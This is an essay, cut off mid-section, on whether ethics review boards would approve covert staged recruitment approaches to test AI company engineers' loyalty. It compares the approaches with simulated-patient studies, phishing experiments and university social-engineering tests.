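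A board can have good reasons to approve a design like this. The researchers were studying firms' practices, the exchange usually took a few emails, and no customer went on to launder money. They could also report results by country and type of request without naming a firm. Telling the firms beforehand would have ruined the comparison, since a firm expecting a test would have asked for every document.

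But individual employees wrote the replies, and one who offered to help a suspicious client could get in trouble if the employer found out. The board's approval therefore depends heavily on keeping the answers confidential. A company that stages an approach to its own engineer normally intends to learn who said what. So the *Global Shell Games* approval is a reasonable precedent for Step 1 and perhaps Step 3, if the company sees only totals, but a poor one for a test that reports on named people.

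### How the staging changed who agreed

In these experiments, whether people agreed depended partly on how the researchers designed the test, often more than one would expect if agreeing were simply a matter of character. Nine students agreed when offered immunity, compared with one without it. A nearly universal error became rare, apparently because the drug was familiar, the doctor was known and colleagues were available.

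People are not good at allowing for the effect of circumstances on such decisions. In a second experiment by West and colleagues, other students read about the burglary plan and explained why someone might agree or refuse. They put more weight on character, and less on circumstances, than the students who had faced the decision. In a 1973 experiment, Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked people to give campus tours for pay. A quarter agreed at 50 cents an hour and two-thirds at $1.50. Observers nevertheless thought the people who accepted were more likely to help a charity for nothing than the people who refused.

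A security manager reading the report of a staged approach would be in the observers' position. The manager would see that an engineer said yes, and would probably underestimate how much the amount of money, the cover story or the time pressure influenced the decision. Statistics about how other people behaved might not help much. Researchers told people that 65% of the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments had given what the volunteers believed were the strongest electric shocks, but this hardly changed how harshly people judged those volunteers.

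Simulated recruitment is a poor way to sort good employees from bad, because the result depends on the offer. A company might fail most of its engineers with a strong enough offer, and would pass nearly all of them with a weak one, including some who would be a real risk. The test could still show whether an engineer would give in to a clever approach. A company might reasonably want to know that, whatever the engineer's reason, because real spies also choose their staging well.

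The burglary and grading experiments compared different versions of an offer, so they could show what made people more or less likely to agree. A company could learn something similar by comparing, for example, engineers who had an easy way to consult a colleague with engineers who did not. It would need a decent number of people in each group, and there may be too few engineers with access to the weights.

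### Which designs would a board approve today?

Boards differ, so any answer is a prediction, but they would all start from roughly the same place. According to *Bending Our Ethics Code*, psychologists agree, at a minimum, that deception should be a last resort.

A review board would probably approve the shell-company design. It might cut the hint of terrorism, which could alarm an employee or lead to a pointless police report, and it would want a plan to protect anyone who gave an incriminating answer. Apart from these concerns, the risk is low, and there is no obvious substitute for the deception.

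The grading experiment could pass ethics review with changes. A board would probably want small bribes, strict confidentiality, review by a committee in the country concerned, and a prompt debriefing that lets participants withdraw their data. It would ask which parts the researchers could move to a laboratory. It would also have to decide whether learning that you take bribes is a harm people meet in ordinary life, and some boards would decide that it isn't.

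Hofling's experiment would be much harder to get approved today. According to Simply Psychology, a modern committee would not pass it without strict conditions, and researchers now have a better way to study much of what it set out to study. In 2020 Delaloye and colleagues put 48 medical teams through a simulated emergency in which an actor playing a senior doctor gave an incorrect drug order. Half of the teams followed it. Staff in a simulation know that the patient is not real, but researchers can still hide from them that the order is deliberately wrong, so a board would want to know why a covert call to a working ward was necessary.

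The burglary study would almost certainly fail two of the Common Rule's five conditions for a waiver, whatever its scientific value. The researchers asked people to join a serious crime, and those who agreed had to live with having agreed. It is hard to call that minimal risk or to say that it leaves their welfare unaffected. Step 4 has the same problem, and the engineer has more to lose than the students did, because the person inviting the crime is secretly working for the engineer's employer.

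## Which covert tests of people at work have ethics boards approved?

Ethics boards have approved many tests in which doctors, receptionists, pharmacists and office workers dealt with invented patients, customers or emails without knowing that researchers were behind them. In most of them, the request was ordinary, the test took a few minutes, and the researchers kept individual results confidential. These tests are better precedents for the engineer's case than the burglary study, because they took place at work and boards reviewed them under modern rules. But they probably make boards look more permissive than they are, since researchers rarely publish a design that a board has refused.

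### Simulated patients

A simulated patient is an actor who visits or telephones a clinic with an invented complaint. The staff believe the patient is real. The actor follows a script so that every clinic faces the same problem. Afterwards, the actor records what the staff asked, advised and prescribed. Researchers use the method because doctors tend to take more care when they know someone is watching, and may describe better care than they usually give. When the actor only telephones, often to ask for an appointment, people usually call the method "mystery shopping" or "secret shopping".

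HHS tried to use the method in 2011 but dropped the plan. Fiegl (2011), in *Why HHS abandoned "mystery shopper" study*, describes a $347,000 plan to telephone more than 4,000 medical practices in nine states. Callers posing as patients would ring each practice twice, once claiming to have private insurance and once claiming to be on a public programme, to see whether it treated them differently. Callers would then ring 465 practices a third time, tell them about the study and ask the same questions.

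HHS announced the plan on 28 April. The New York Times covered it on the front page on 27 June, and HHS dropped it the next day. Republicans in Congress had accused the administration of trying to "spy on" physicians, but HHS said it was responding to public comments, not political pressure.

Two of the critics raised points that an ethics board would also raise. Glen Stream, president-elect of the American Academy of Family Physicians, said the department could simply ask doctors whether they accepted publicly insured patients. Cecil Wilson, a former president of the American Medical Association, said earlier studies had already shown the problem. If either was right, the deception was unnecessary. The 465 open calls would have helped to settle Stream's point by showing whether practices answered differently when callers said they were doing research.

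Researchers kept using the method after the row. Karin Rhodes, an emergency physician at the University of Pennsylvania, later led a study using almost 13,000 such calls in ten states. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, practices offered appointments to 85% of callers who said they had private insurance and 58% of those who said they had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

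A federal rule requires every state that uses private Medicaid plans to commission secret-shopper surveys of them each year. The National Health Law Program's *Secret Shopper Surveys* gives 2028 as the starting date and reports that 28 states were already using such surveys in 2022. CMS's *Medicaid and CHIP Policy Implementation Roadmap* still listed the requirement in April 2026. These surveys are regulatory checks rather than research, so they don't show what an ethics board would accept, but they make it easier to argue that covert calls are a normal part of working in a doctor's office.

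### Rhodes and Miller's analysis

Rhodes and Miller (2012) used the shelved HHS study to work out when this kind of deception is ethical. They accepted that asking for consent protects people's autonomy and shields them from unreasonable risk. But they also treated scientific validity as an ethical requirement, because only the value of the knowledge can justify the risks to the people studied, even if they have consented.

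They concluded that researchers can ethically use simulated patients without consent if the contact is minimally intrusive, the risks and burdens are minimal, the data stay confidential and the results could be useful to society. They added that the need for consent grows as researchers interact more with their subjects.

Longer contact takes up more of a person's time, reveals more about them, and gives them more reason to feel betrayed when they learn of the deception.

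This is a difficulty for simulated recruitment. By Step 3, the engineer has exchanged messages with the fake consultant, done a piece of work, accepted payment and perhaps come to like the consultant. Real recruiters rely on that relationship, so the more closely a company imitates them, the weaker its case for testing staff without their consent.

The content of the contact matters as well as the amount. A two-minute call that includes a threat could do far more harm than an hour's consultation about a cough, so a company could not make Step 5 acceptable by keeping it short.

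Rhodes also had a professional interest in the method she was defending, so it helps to look at what boards accepted from other researchers.

### How boards justified waivers

For one of the largest studies, *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2018), researchers sent 24 actors to 1,203 health facilities in Mumbai and Patna in 2014 and 2015. Some actors described a few weeks of cough and fever. Others brought an X-ray or a positive laboratory test, or said they had not finished an earlier treatment. Across the 2,652 visits analysed, providers managed only about 37% of cases correctly, even by a lenient standard.

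Two ethics boards, one in Montreal and one in Delhi, waived the requirement for the providers' consent because asking for it might have led the providers to identify the actors, and because the boards found no more than minimal risk to either group. The providers met at association meetings and through local tuberculosis programmes, where they could have shared information about the study. The researchers had drawn on Rhodes and Miller's analysis when they applied for the waiver.

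The first reason applies at least as well to an AI company, because engineers who share an office and a messaging system could warn one another about a test within minutes. The second reason is harder to apply, because Kwan and colleagues reported results for whole cities and types of provider, whereas an employer normally wants to identify individuals.

The boards also paid attention to the actors, whom the researchers trained to avoid injections and other harm during the visits. A company would owe similar care to whoever plays the false consultant, who may have to deal with an angry engineer or a police report.

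The study also tested consistency in Patna, where a second actor took the same story to 109 providers who had already heard it. The providers did the same things about 75% of the time, mistakes included. So a covert test can measure something fairly stable about a person if the staging stays the same. But this one measured medical habits, which gives little reason to assume that loyalty under temptation is equally stable.

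Researchers in Britain have used much shorter contacts. In the *Receptionist rECognition and rEferral of PaTients with Stroke (RECEPTS) study*, they planned ten covert calls to each doctors' practice over three months, each no longer than two minutes, to test whether receptionists would recognise a stroke. A Scottish research-ethics service approved the plan.

In *Evaluating adherence to patient registration paperwork guidelines*, researchers telephoned English practices to check whether they demanded photo identification or proof of address from new patients, contrary to National Health Service guidance. A board at the University of Southern California approved the study. The researchers defended the deception by arguing that staff might give a flattering answer in an interview, that access to care is important for vulnerable people, that the staff's identities would stay confidential, and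 that the calls would take little time.

That study resembles the engineer's case in that the researchers were looking for people who broke a rule. But the callers asked what the practice required without persuading anyone to break the rule. Some staff's answers showed that their practice was already breaking the guidance. An employer who listens for what engineers already tell strangers is doing something similar, but one who offers to buy secrets is creating an opportunity for the offence.

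### Keeping names out of the results

Confidentiality appears in nearly all of these justifications, and some researchers took careful steps to protect it. In *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior*, healthy students visited doctors and pretended to be ill. The researchers gave each clinic a number, and after the visit they destroyed the sheet that linked the numbers to addresses.

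*Secret shopper studies*, an article on the method, says that many such studies qualify for exemption from the usual IRB requirements, but that researchers still need to consider how they will disclose their findings, especially if they record unsafe or illegal behaviour.

*Incognito standardized patients for studying healthcare stigma* (Meng, Fei and colleagues, 2026) discusses the danger to people's careers. Actors posing as patients tested whether healthcare providers gave worse care to patients with HIV or to gay and bisexual men. The providers had agreed to take part in a study of communication with "marginalized patients", but the researchers had not told them it concerned HIV and sexual orientation. The researchers analysed the results by group, but a data breach could still link a named provider to discriminatory behaviour and damage that person's job or reputation.

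Meng and colleagues concede that this harm may be greater than minimal. They argue that the overall risk can still be minimal if a breach is unlikely enough, and recommend telling people that a breach is possible when asking for consent. The argument seems reasonable for a university that guards its data well, but it does not help an employer whose purpose is to learn the names.

National law can also limit the effect of a board's waiver. *Deception and informed consent in studies with incognito simulated standardized patients* (Daniels, Boffa and colleagues, 2023) reviews researchers' experience with these studies since 2012. Researchers in the United States and Canada have commonly asked their boards to waive the healthcare providers' consent, but most of the studies took place in other countries. The paper's main case is South Africa, where the constitution protects informed consent. A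 North American board's waiver could not by itself settle whether researchers may proceed without consent there, and an AI developer with offices in several countries could run into the same problem.

### The letter to the German pharmacies

Researchers in Germany found a partial substitute for consent. For *The Quality of Counseling for Headache OTC Medications in German Community Pharmacies*, Langer and Kunow (2022) sent eight simulated customers to all 42 pharmacies in Potsdam. Each pharmacy received four visits in autumn 2020, 168 in total. The customers asked for something for a headache, either for themselves or for a boyfriend or girlfriend.

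A university ethics committee approved the study, and the researchers did not ask the pharmacies for consent. But they wrote to every pharmacy beforehand, explaining the study's background and method. The letter gave the timing only as "visits will take place in 2020" and did not describe the scenarios. Afterwards, each pharmacy received its own results alongside the other pharmacies' anonymised results.

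The median score for the quality of advice was three out of nine, so the letter evidently did not lead everyone to give good advice. It may still have had some effect, but the researchers could not measure it because they had no comparison group of pharmacies that had received no letter.

The letter fell well short of consent. Pharmacies were told about the study, not asked whether they would take part, and some of their staff may never have seen the letter. But it did remove one reasonable grievance, because the pharmacies knew that such visits were coming. A company could easily do the same by telling staff that the security team may stage false approaches sometime in the next year.

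### Phishing experiments

Phishing experiments are closer to the engineer's case in one way, because the researchers pretend to be attackers. In April 2005, a team at Indiana University sent false emails to students aged 18 to 24, after collecting public information from social networking sites about who was friends with whom (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005, *Social Phishing*). Some students received a message that appeared to come from a friend, while a control group received the same message from an invented stranger with a university email address.

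The message linked to a site outside the university's domain that asked for the student's university password. The university's system checked each password, and the researchers never stored any. When the message appeared to come from a friend, 349 of 487 students (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 of 94 (16%) in the control group.

The university's IRB treated the project as two studies. It exempted the collection of public information from oversight, but the full committee reviewed the phishing and waived consent because a warning would have changed the result. After the experiment, the researchers sent the students a debriefing email that explained their part in it and invited them to post comments on a website.

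The final version of *Social Phishing*, published in 2007, describes how people reacted. Of the 1,731 people involved, 30 complained to the campus support centre and seven asked the researchers to exclude them. Most of the 440 comments posted on the site in its first three days were supportive, but others were furious, and some called for the university to fire the researchers or for the authorities to prosecute them. The researchers then had to close the site because of abusive posts, some from outsiders attacking the students who had complained.

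The small number of complaints is only weak evidence that the experiment did little harm. Hundreds of people were fooled, but no one who commented admitted to it, and someone too embarrassed to admit being fooled may also be too embarrassed to complain.

The experiment also affected people the researchers were not testing. The 1,731 included 810 people whose names and addresses the researchers had used as false senders. Some of them heard about the messages from their friends and thought their computers had a virus. If a tester posing as a consultant told an engineer that a colleague had recommended the firm, that colleague would be in much the same position.

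Since the Indiana study of students, researchers have run similar experiments on employees inside companies. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a team worked with a company's head of information security and its data protection officer to test different kinds of anti-phishing training. The employees knew that their company sometimes sent simulated phishing emails, but nobody told them about the study. The team's IRB waived informed consent.

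The team said that failing had no negative consequences, although employees in one group had to take a training course after failing twice. At the end, everyone received an email explaining the experiment and had 60 days to opt out. They had already been deceived by then, so opting out could only remove their data from the study.

The researchers argued that the study added no stress, because the company already ran phishing tests and its staff knew about them. They acknowledged that some employees might still lose trust in the company. The argument about stress is fairly convincing for phishing tests, which are now routine at many large employers. A 2025 study by Grant Ho and colleagues, for example, covered eight months of simulated phishing and more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health. Staged recruitment approaches are not yet routine at AI companies, so an AI company could not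 make the same argument for them.

Neither the Indiana students nor the company's employees had a chance to refuse before the experiment began. Resnik and Finn argue in *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* that people should have that chance. Boards have therefore approved experiments without a protection that some of the ethicists who defend such experiments would ask for.

### Laptops and keys at Twente

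*Two Methodologies for Physical Penetration Testing Using Social Engineering* (Trajce Dimkov and colleagues, 2010) describes one set of face-to-face tests on staff at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The researchers gave staff members laptops to look after, and students then tried to get the laptops by deceiving people in the building. The person looking after the laptop knew about the test in one version but not in the other.

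By the usual account, Dimkov and colleagues set five requirements for a covert test of employees. The test should be realistic, so that staff behave as they normally would, and it should respect the employees and the trust between them. It should also be repeatable and not disrupt work, and testers should record everything they do. The first two requirements conflict, because a realistic test depends on deceiving the people whose trust it is supposed to respect. The researchers tried to manage this by limiting who they deceived and by using laptops they had supplied, so nobody lost anything of their own.

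Under this approach, the organisation's security officer authorises the test. The officer wants the results, so this is a weaker safeguard than approval by an independent ethics board. The Twente tests are therefore better evidence of what careful researchers considered respectful than of what a board would require.

Jan-Willem Bullée and colleagues reported another test in *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (2015). Students visited 118 university employees in their offices and asked them to hand over their keys. Some of the employees had received a leaflet and other reminders not to do this. According to the figures usually quoted, about 37% of those reminded gave up their keys, compared with about 63% of those who had received no reminder.

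The request for the keys is the test most like Step 3, because a stranger with a false story asked an employee for something the employee was supposed to protect. But nobody offered any money, and an employee who gave a key to a plausible visitor had probably been too trusting or too polite, which most people would find embarrassing but bearable to learn about themselves. The researchers were also comparing two groups to see whether the reminders worked, so they did not need to report individuals to the university.

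### What the approved tests had in common

The tests that boards approved usually had four features, and the Twente tests shared most of them. The contact was short, the task was an ordinary part of the person's work, the results did not name anyone, and nobody offered a reward or made a threat to get the person to break a rule. There were exceptions, such as the company that sent employees for training after they failed twice. The engineer's five steps compare with them as follows:

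| Feature | Step 1: contact | Step 2: harmless paid work | Step 3: request for non-public information | Step 4: offer to buy secrets | Step 5: threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short contact | Yes | No | Only if Step 2 is left out | No | Not after Steps 1 to 4 |
| Ordinary task | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Unnamed results | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| No reward or threat for breaking a rule | Yes | Yes, if staff may take outside work | Only if no payment is involved | No | No |

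Whether the results identify individuals depends more on the employer than on the step. A company could hire an outside team to run Step 1 and ask only for the percentage of engineers who reported the message. The same arrangement would probably fail at Step 4, because a company that learned one of its engineers had agreed to sell the weights would want to know which one. If only a dozen people have access to the weights, the company might be able to guess who it was.

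## Is a simulated recruitment approach a minimal risk?

Step 1, the first contact, probably poses minimal risk. Steps 4 and 5, the offer to buy secrets and the threat, almost certainly exceed minimal risk. The risk in Steps 2 and 3 depends mostly on how long the approach lasts and what the employer does with the results.

### The definition

Under section 46.102(j) of the Common Rule, research is minimal risk if the probability and magnitude of the anticipated harm or discomfort are "not greater in and of themselves than those ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations or tests. University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks*, a policy page updated in June 2026, gives this current wording and the example of taking a little blood from a healthy person, which is no riskier in a study than at a check-up.

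A board has to consider both how likely a harm is (its probability) and how bad it would be (its magnitude). An unwanted message might mildly irritate most engineers, which would be acceptable, but a small chance of ending someone's career might not be. Harm also means more than injury. The University of Washington's definition of *minimal risk* for its researchers includes psychological, social, economic and legal risks.

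Boards often rely on intuition, and they disagree. Rid, Emanuel and Wendler, in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research* (2010), cite a survey of IRB chairs in the United States in which 23% called an allergy skin test minimal risk, 43% a minor increase over minimal risk, and 27% more than a minor increase. Chairs who disagree this much about a skin test would probably also disagree about a simulated recruitment approach.

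Rid and colleagues propose a four-step method:

1. List the harms that the research might cause.
2. Place each harm on a seven-level scale, from negligible to catastrophic.
3. Estimate how likely each harm is.
4. Compare that likelihood with the likelihood of equally serious harms in an everyday activity that people already accept, such as driving or sport.

The research is minimal risk only if every possible harm meets that standard, so a low risk of headaches cannot make up for a high risk of something worse. A month of moderate insomnia counts as a "moderate" harm, on the same level as a simple broken bone. An engineer who thinks a foreign spy is interested in them could easily sleep badly for a month. A board would then ask whether the test would cause such insomnia more often than driving or sport causes simple broken bones.

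But the scale has no examples of social or economic harm, because Rid and colleagues thought these depended too much on context. Losing a career is probably the most serious harm the engineer faces, so a board would have to decide for itself how serious that harm is on the scale.

### Why so much depends on the answer

The first of the five conditions for waiving or altering consent is that the research poses no more than minimal risk. The University of Pittsburgh's *Waivers* notes that the regulations make no provision for deception in riskier research. The University of Colorado Boulder also accepts deception only within that limit.

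Other provisions for research without consent don't fit a recruitment test. One covers projects that state or local officials run or approve to evaluate public benefit or service programmes. Another covers planned research in medical emergencies, when patients may be unable to consent. The rule also lets researchers gather some information without consent while looking for suitable participants, but this would not cover the test itself.

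A board normally weighs a study's risks against its likely benefits, but it cannot waive consent for a test above minimal risk, even if the company could show that the test would prevent the theft of its model weights. A company not subject to the Common Rule can ignore this limit, but it could not then say that it follows the research standards.

### Whose daily life?

An engineer at a leading AI company probably hears from recruiters far more often than most people do, and may occasionally hear from a spy. A false approach might therefore be fairly ordinary if "daily life" means the engineer's own life, which ethicists call the relative interpretation. Under the absolute interpretation, which uses an average person's life, the later steps are not ordinary at all.

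The relative interpretation has some historical support. By the usual account, HHS explained when it adopted the definition in 1981 that the definition referred to the daily lives of the research subjects. Supporters also argue that a relative standard lets boards take account of different cultures and that board members can be trusted to prevent abuse.

The main objection to the daily-life standard is that researchers could do more to people whose lives are already dangerous. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* points out that it would seem to let researchers expose children in a war zone to enormous risks for other people's benefit. South Africa's Medical Research Council avoids this by referring to daily life in "a stable society". Relias Media's *National Bioethics Advisory Commission Recommendations on Research Involving Human Participants*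 reports that a US presidential commission recommended using the general population as the baseline.

HHS's advisory committee on research protections (SACHRP) took a similar view in a 2008 letter. It advised boards to keep the threshold fixed at the risks familiar to "the average person", but to estimate how the research would affect the actual participants. Participants' experience can therefore make a study less harmful without raising the amount of harm that counts as minimal.

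SACHRP gave examples in an appendix, also on the HHS website. Outpatients with schizophrenia are used to long interviews about their symptoms, so another will probably upset them less than it would other people. Leukaemia patients may be used to bone marrow biopsies, but another biopsy hurts just as much and is just as likely to cause an infection.

An engineer who gets a recruiter's message every week will probably not be troubled by one more, so experience reduces the harm of Step 1 but not the harm of being dismissed after Step 4.

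Some engineers may also be more vulnerable than others. Someone with family in the country the false spy appears to represent could find Step 5 terrifying. In another of SACHRP's examples, an exercise test was minimal risk for young athletes but not for older people with possible heart trouble, and the committee classed the whole study as above minimal risk because it included both groups. A company that tested all its engineers would have to judge the test by its effect on the most vulnerable group. Excluding that group might mean selecting people by national origin, which raises the problem of justice again.

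According to the University of Washington, the risks of daily life in the Defense Department's version of the standard do not include the inherent risks that service members, police officers and first responders face on duty. Being approached by a spy is a similar occupational risk for someone who guards model weights.

The absolute interpretation is better for this case. An employer should protect its engineers from real spies' approaches, but under the relative interpretation it could do more to them the more often spies targeted them. The choice of interpretation also probably makes no difference to steps 1, 4 and 5. Step 1 passes on either, since most people get unwanted messages from strangers. Steps 4 and 5 would pass on the relative interpretation only if AI engineers were regularly bribed and threatened, and there is little public evidence that they are.

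### Other yardsticks

Some ethicists would compare the risks of research with those of routine examinations of healthy people, rather than with those of daily life. The philosopher Loretta Kopelman prefers this comparison because daily life includes some serious dangers. David Resnik prefers it because he thinks a clear standard, applied consistently, is fairer than a flexible one. This would be a strict test for simulated recruitment, because a psychologist may ask whether someone has ever been tempted to steal, but does not secretly send a person to offer them money for stealing.

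Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, objects that doctors carry out routine examinations for the patient's benefit, so their risks are a poor guide to what researchers may do for the benefit of others. Binik is writing about children, who cannot give informed consent. The engineer is an adult but can't give informed consent either, because nobody can consent to a test they don't know about.

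David Wendler, who co-wrote the four-step method, has proposed comparing research with charitable activities, since both are meant to help other people. The comparison seems useful for a test whose benefits go mostly to the company and the public. People accept that a volunteer might get hurt digging a well, but they would be much less likely to accept a charity secretly offering its treasurer a bribe, however useful the result.

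Binik thinks that charity is too narrow a comparison and defends the daily-life standard. On this view, it is reasonable to accept everyday risks for the sake of a worthwhile life. Parents drive their children to the shops without looking up the accident statistics, and would probably still drive if they knew them. This argument supports Step 1, because engineers who want to hear about new work and ideas have to put up with some messages from strangers. It doesn't support Step 5, because people don't accept threats for the sake of anything they value.

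Binik also criticizes an older defence of the standard, which holds that research risks replace the ones people would have faced anyway. For example, a child who is in a clinic can't fall off a bicycle at the same time. But the effects of an experimental drug can continue after the child leaves the clinic and goes cycling, so its risks add to those of cycling. An engineer's fear could also continue long after the false consultant's last message.

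Official opinion in the United States mostly favours the absolute interpretation, but the wider debate about minimal risk continues. In *How best to interpret the minimal risk threshold in the EU Regulation*, Różyńska (2025) asks how to apply the concept to clinical trials in Europe.

### The harms at each step

University of Arizona (2022) lists harms its researchers should consider before deceiving anyone, including shame, guilt, stress, a feeling of having been manipulated, distrust of researchers and pressure to act against one's own will. An employer's test could cause all of these, and the engineer could also lose their job.

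A simulated recruitment approach can harm an engineer through the encounter itself or through what the employer does afterwards. The first kind of harm can occur even if the employer never finds out who was tested.

| Step | Harm from the encounter | Harm from the employer's use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1: contact | Wasted time, slight worry, suspicion of real messages later | A bad mark for replying or for not reporting the message |
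| 2: harmless paid work | Hours spent on a false client, embarrassment, a sense of betrayal | Discipline for taking outside work without permission |
| 3: request for non-public information | Pressure to betray a confidence, worry about having said too much, unwelcome self-knowledge | Lost access or promotion, dismissal, a claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement |
| 4: offer to buy secrets | Fear of being involved with spies, guilt, severe unwelcome self-knowledge | Dismissal, a ruined reputation, a criminal investigation |
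| 5: threat | Acute fear for oneself or one's family, and anything the engineer does to escape the danger | The same as Step 4, even if the engineer gave in only out of fear |

An engineer who tried to sell the weights at Step 4 could still face legal liability even though the buyer was fake, because US trade-secret law covers attempts as well as completed thefts.

The risk to an engineer who tries to sell the weights is not minimal just because the engineer may deserve the consequences as a matter of discipline. One of SACHRP's examples is a study of memory in people who were dependent on cocaine. The memory tests were harmless, but participants could lose their jobs or face prosecution if anyone found out they had taken part. The committee counted those harms in full, although the participants were breaking the law and already lived with the risk of arrest.

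The committee also thought that proper data protection could bring the cocaine study below the threshold. It reached a similar conclusion about a survey of workers' opinions of their supervisors, where the main danger was that someone might be punished for an answer. A company could likewise remove most of the harms in the table's last column by arranging never to learn who did what.

If the company does learn the names, the risk at Step 4 becomes very hard to defend. The lowest rate of agreement in the burglary experiment was 5%. If engineers accepted a false offer at that rate and the company dismissed everyone who accepted, each engineer tested would have, on average, a one in 20 chance of losing their job. Few everyday activities carry a comparable risk. The true rate among engineers could be much lower, but a board has to judge the plan before anyone knows that rate.

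Removing the names would help less with harms from the encounter itself, because a threat frightens an engineer just as much whether or not the employer keeps a record.

### Unwelcome self-knowledge

Unwelcome self-knowledge is sometimes called "inflicted insight", according to guidance from Oklahoma State University. Researchers who give someone a false low score on an intelligence test can correct the false impression by explaining that they made up the score, but no explanation can undo a real agreement to do wrong, as with the burglary students.

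Sometimes the debriefing itself causes harm. An Online Ethics Center discussion considers people who learn from a debriefing how easily an experiment swayed them into not helping in an emergency. They may blame their own character, and the experimenter cannot know which of them already think badly of themselves.

This could easily happen at Step 3. An engineer might mention an unpublished detail to the false consultant, think nothing of it, and learn that it was a serious lapse only when the employer tells them. At Step 4, the engineer already knows what they agreed to do. The explanation brings some relief, because no spy has the weights, but it also reveals that the employer arranged the approach.

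People learn painful things about themselves in ordinary life, such as when they tell a cowardly lie or let down a friend. They much less often discover that they would commit a serious crime for money, and very rarely discover it because their employer set up the opportunity. Probably few review boards would call that an everyday experience.

A simulated recruitment test may benefit some of the staff tested, but that does not make it less risky for the others, because the definition of minimal risk does not subtract benefits from risks. An engineer who learns that flattery works on them may be better prepared for a real spy. Milgram reported that about three-quarters of the participants in his obedience experiments thought they had learned something of personal importance.

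### What deceived people say about it

Most of the evidence comes from students in psychology experiments, and it is fairly reassuring about mild deception. Smith and Richardson's *Amelioration of deception and harm in psychological research* (1983) surveyed 464 undergraduates who had taken part in experiments that term. Those who had been deceived rated their experience more positively than those who had not. Good debriefing also seemed to remove the bad effects among students who felt harmed.

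The students were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the experiments that used deception may have been more unpleasant, or more interesting, for other reasons. Rubin challenged the study in 1985. *On Deceiving Ourselves About Deception. Reply to Rubin* explained that the study had measured students' general impressions of all their research experience, not the effects of particular procedures. The study is therefore a weak guide to any one kind of deception, especially one that probably none of the students had encountered.

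In *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research*, Boynton, Portnoy and Johnson (2013) separately examined misleading instructions, false feedback and unprofessional behaviour by the experimenter. The instructions and feedback did not damage people's mood or trust in psychologists, but the unprofessional behaviour did.

This suggests that people mind how they are treated more than whether they are told the truth. A tester who politely poses as a consultant at Step 1 might therefore do little harm. But Step 5 requires the tester to behave far worse than a rude experimenter. The engineer may also regard the employer's decision to run the test as unprofessional, even if the tester behaves well.

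In another experiment, participants who learned they had been deceived became more suspicious than those who did not, and the difference was still there three months later. For a university, this added suspicion is only a drawback. A company may want its engineers to be more suspicious of consultants, but not of their own security team, and it has no obvious way to produce one without the other.

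Milgram's experiments are closer to Step 4 because they led people to do something they thought was seriously wrong. When Milgram surveyed the participants afterwards, 84% said they were glad to have taken part and only 1.3% were very sorry, according to The Open University. Psychologists have often used these figures to show that even a very stressful deception does little lasting harm.

Later work has made the figures look less reliable. Alex Haslam and colleagues examined the replies in Milgram's archive at Yale. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* reports that Milgram sent the questionnaire to about 800 people together with a report explaining why the deception was necessary, so participants had just read the case for the experiment when they were asked how they felt about it. In their replies, 64% said that the experiment had not bothered them at all since, and about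 a third did not say so.

The writer Gina Perry later interviewed some of the participants and found that one had been furious for days. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) cites her finding that the experimenter at least occasionally failed to debrief people, without Milgram's knowledge. Some of the people surveyed may not have had a proper explanation, so the survey does not show how well people recover after one.

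The results probably show that most participants were not badly hurt. But they had volunteered for a study and never had to see Milgram again, whereas an engineer has to go back to work for the people who ran the test. A company that surveyed its engineers would also get less honest answers, since few people would want to tell their employer that they were still angry about failing a loyalty test.

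### Why phishing tests are a poor precedent for Steps 3 to 5

Boards often accept phishing experiments as minimal risk, and a company might compare its recruitment test to them because both involve an impostor seeking protected information. Resnik and Finn, who defend phishing experiments, give a reason for caution about this comparison. People targeted by a phishing email believe they are logging in to a real website or opening a real document, and their mistake is a failure of attention. They are not asked to betray a confidence or break the law.

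Step 1 is close to phishing in this respect, and Step 2 is not very different if the company allows outside work. In Step 3 the recruiter asks the engineer to betray a confidence, in Step 4 to commit a crime, and in Step 5 the recruiter adds a threat. A board that had already approved phishing studies would still need to assess the risks of Steps 3 to 5 from scratch.

Step 3 is the hardest to classify, because the same request can test either attention or loyalty. If a stranger asks in one short message which software a team uses, an engineer who answers was probably just careless. A board could reasonably call that minimal risk if the detail is trivial and the company never learns who answered. If the same question comes from a consultant who has been paying the engineer for six weeks, answering may feel like returning a favour, and the engineer is likely to be much more upset to learn it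 was a test.

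## Can staff be deceived without consent, or with consent given in advance?

Research rules allow staff to be deceived without consent or with consent given in advance, both within narrow limits. A board could let researchers contact engineers without consent at Step 1, and perhaps ask them one trivial question like those in Step 3. Going further is easier to defend if staff have agreed in advance, but their agreement does not make a threat acceptable. Much depends on whether a warning would ruin the test, and the evidence suggests that a general warning often does less damage than researchers fear.

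### The argument for a waiver

Researchers who want to skip consent usually argue that the question is important, that asking for consent would spoil the answer, and that going without it will not harm anyone's rights or welfare. A board can waive consent if all three claims are true and the risk is minimal. The Common Rule's five conditions for a waiver do not include importance, so an important question cannot make up for it if either of the other claims is false.

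The topic is clearly important, because the theft of a leading model's weights could do enormous damage, but a board would ask about the value of the particular study. As the burglary study suggests, a company that tests one engineer with one staged offer would learn little beyond how that engineer responded to it. A study of whether training makes engineers more likely to report strangers is more likely to count as important, because the company could use the answer.

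In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive! Ethical Questions in Phishing Research*, Salah El-Din (2012) explains why studying people openly might distort the results. In surveys, people leave out attacks that they never noticed or are embarrassed about. In laboratories, they know that the danger isn't real, and participants in one web-security experiment did not protect the data as if it were their own. Salah El-Din concludes that phishing research needs deception, but reports that ethics committees reject most studies of this kind.

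This supports hiding which message is the test. It does not show that the company must also hide the fact that it runs tests.

### What "could not practicably be carried out" means

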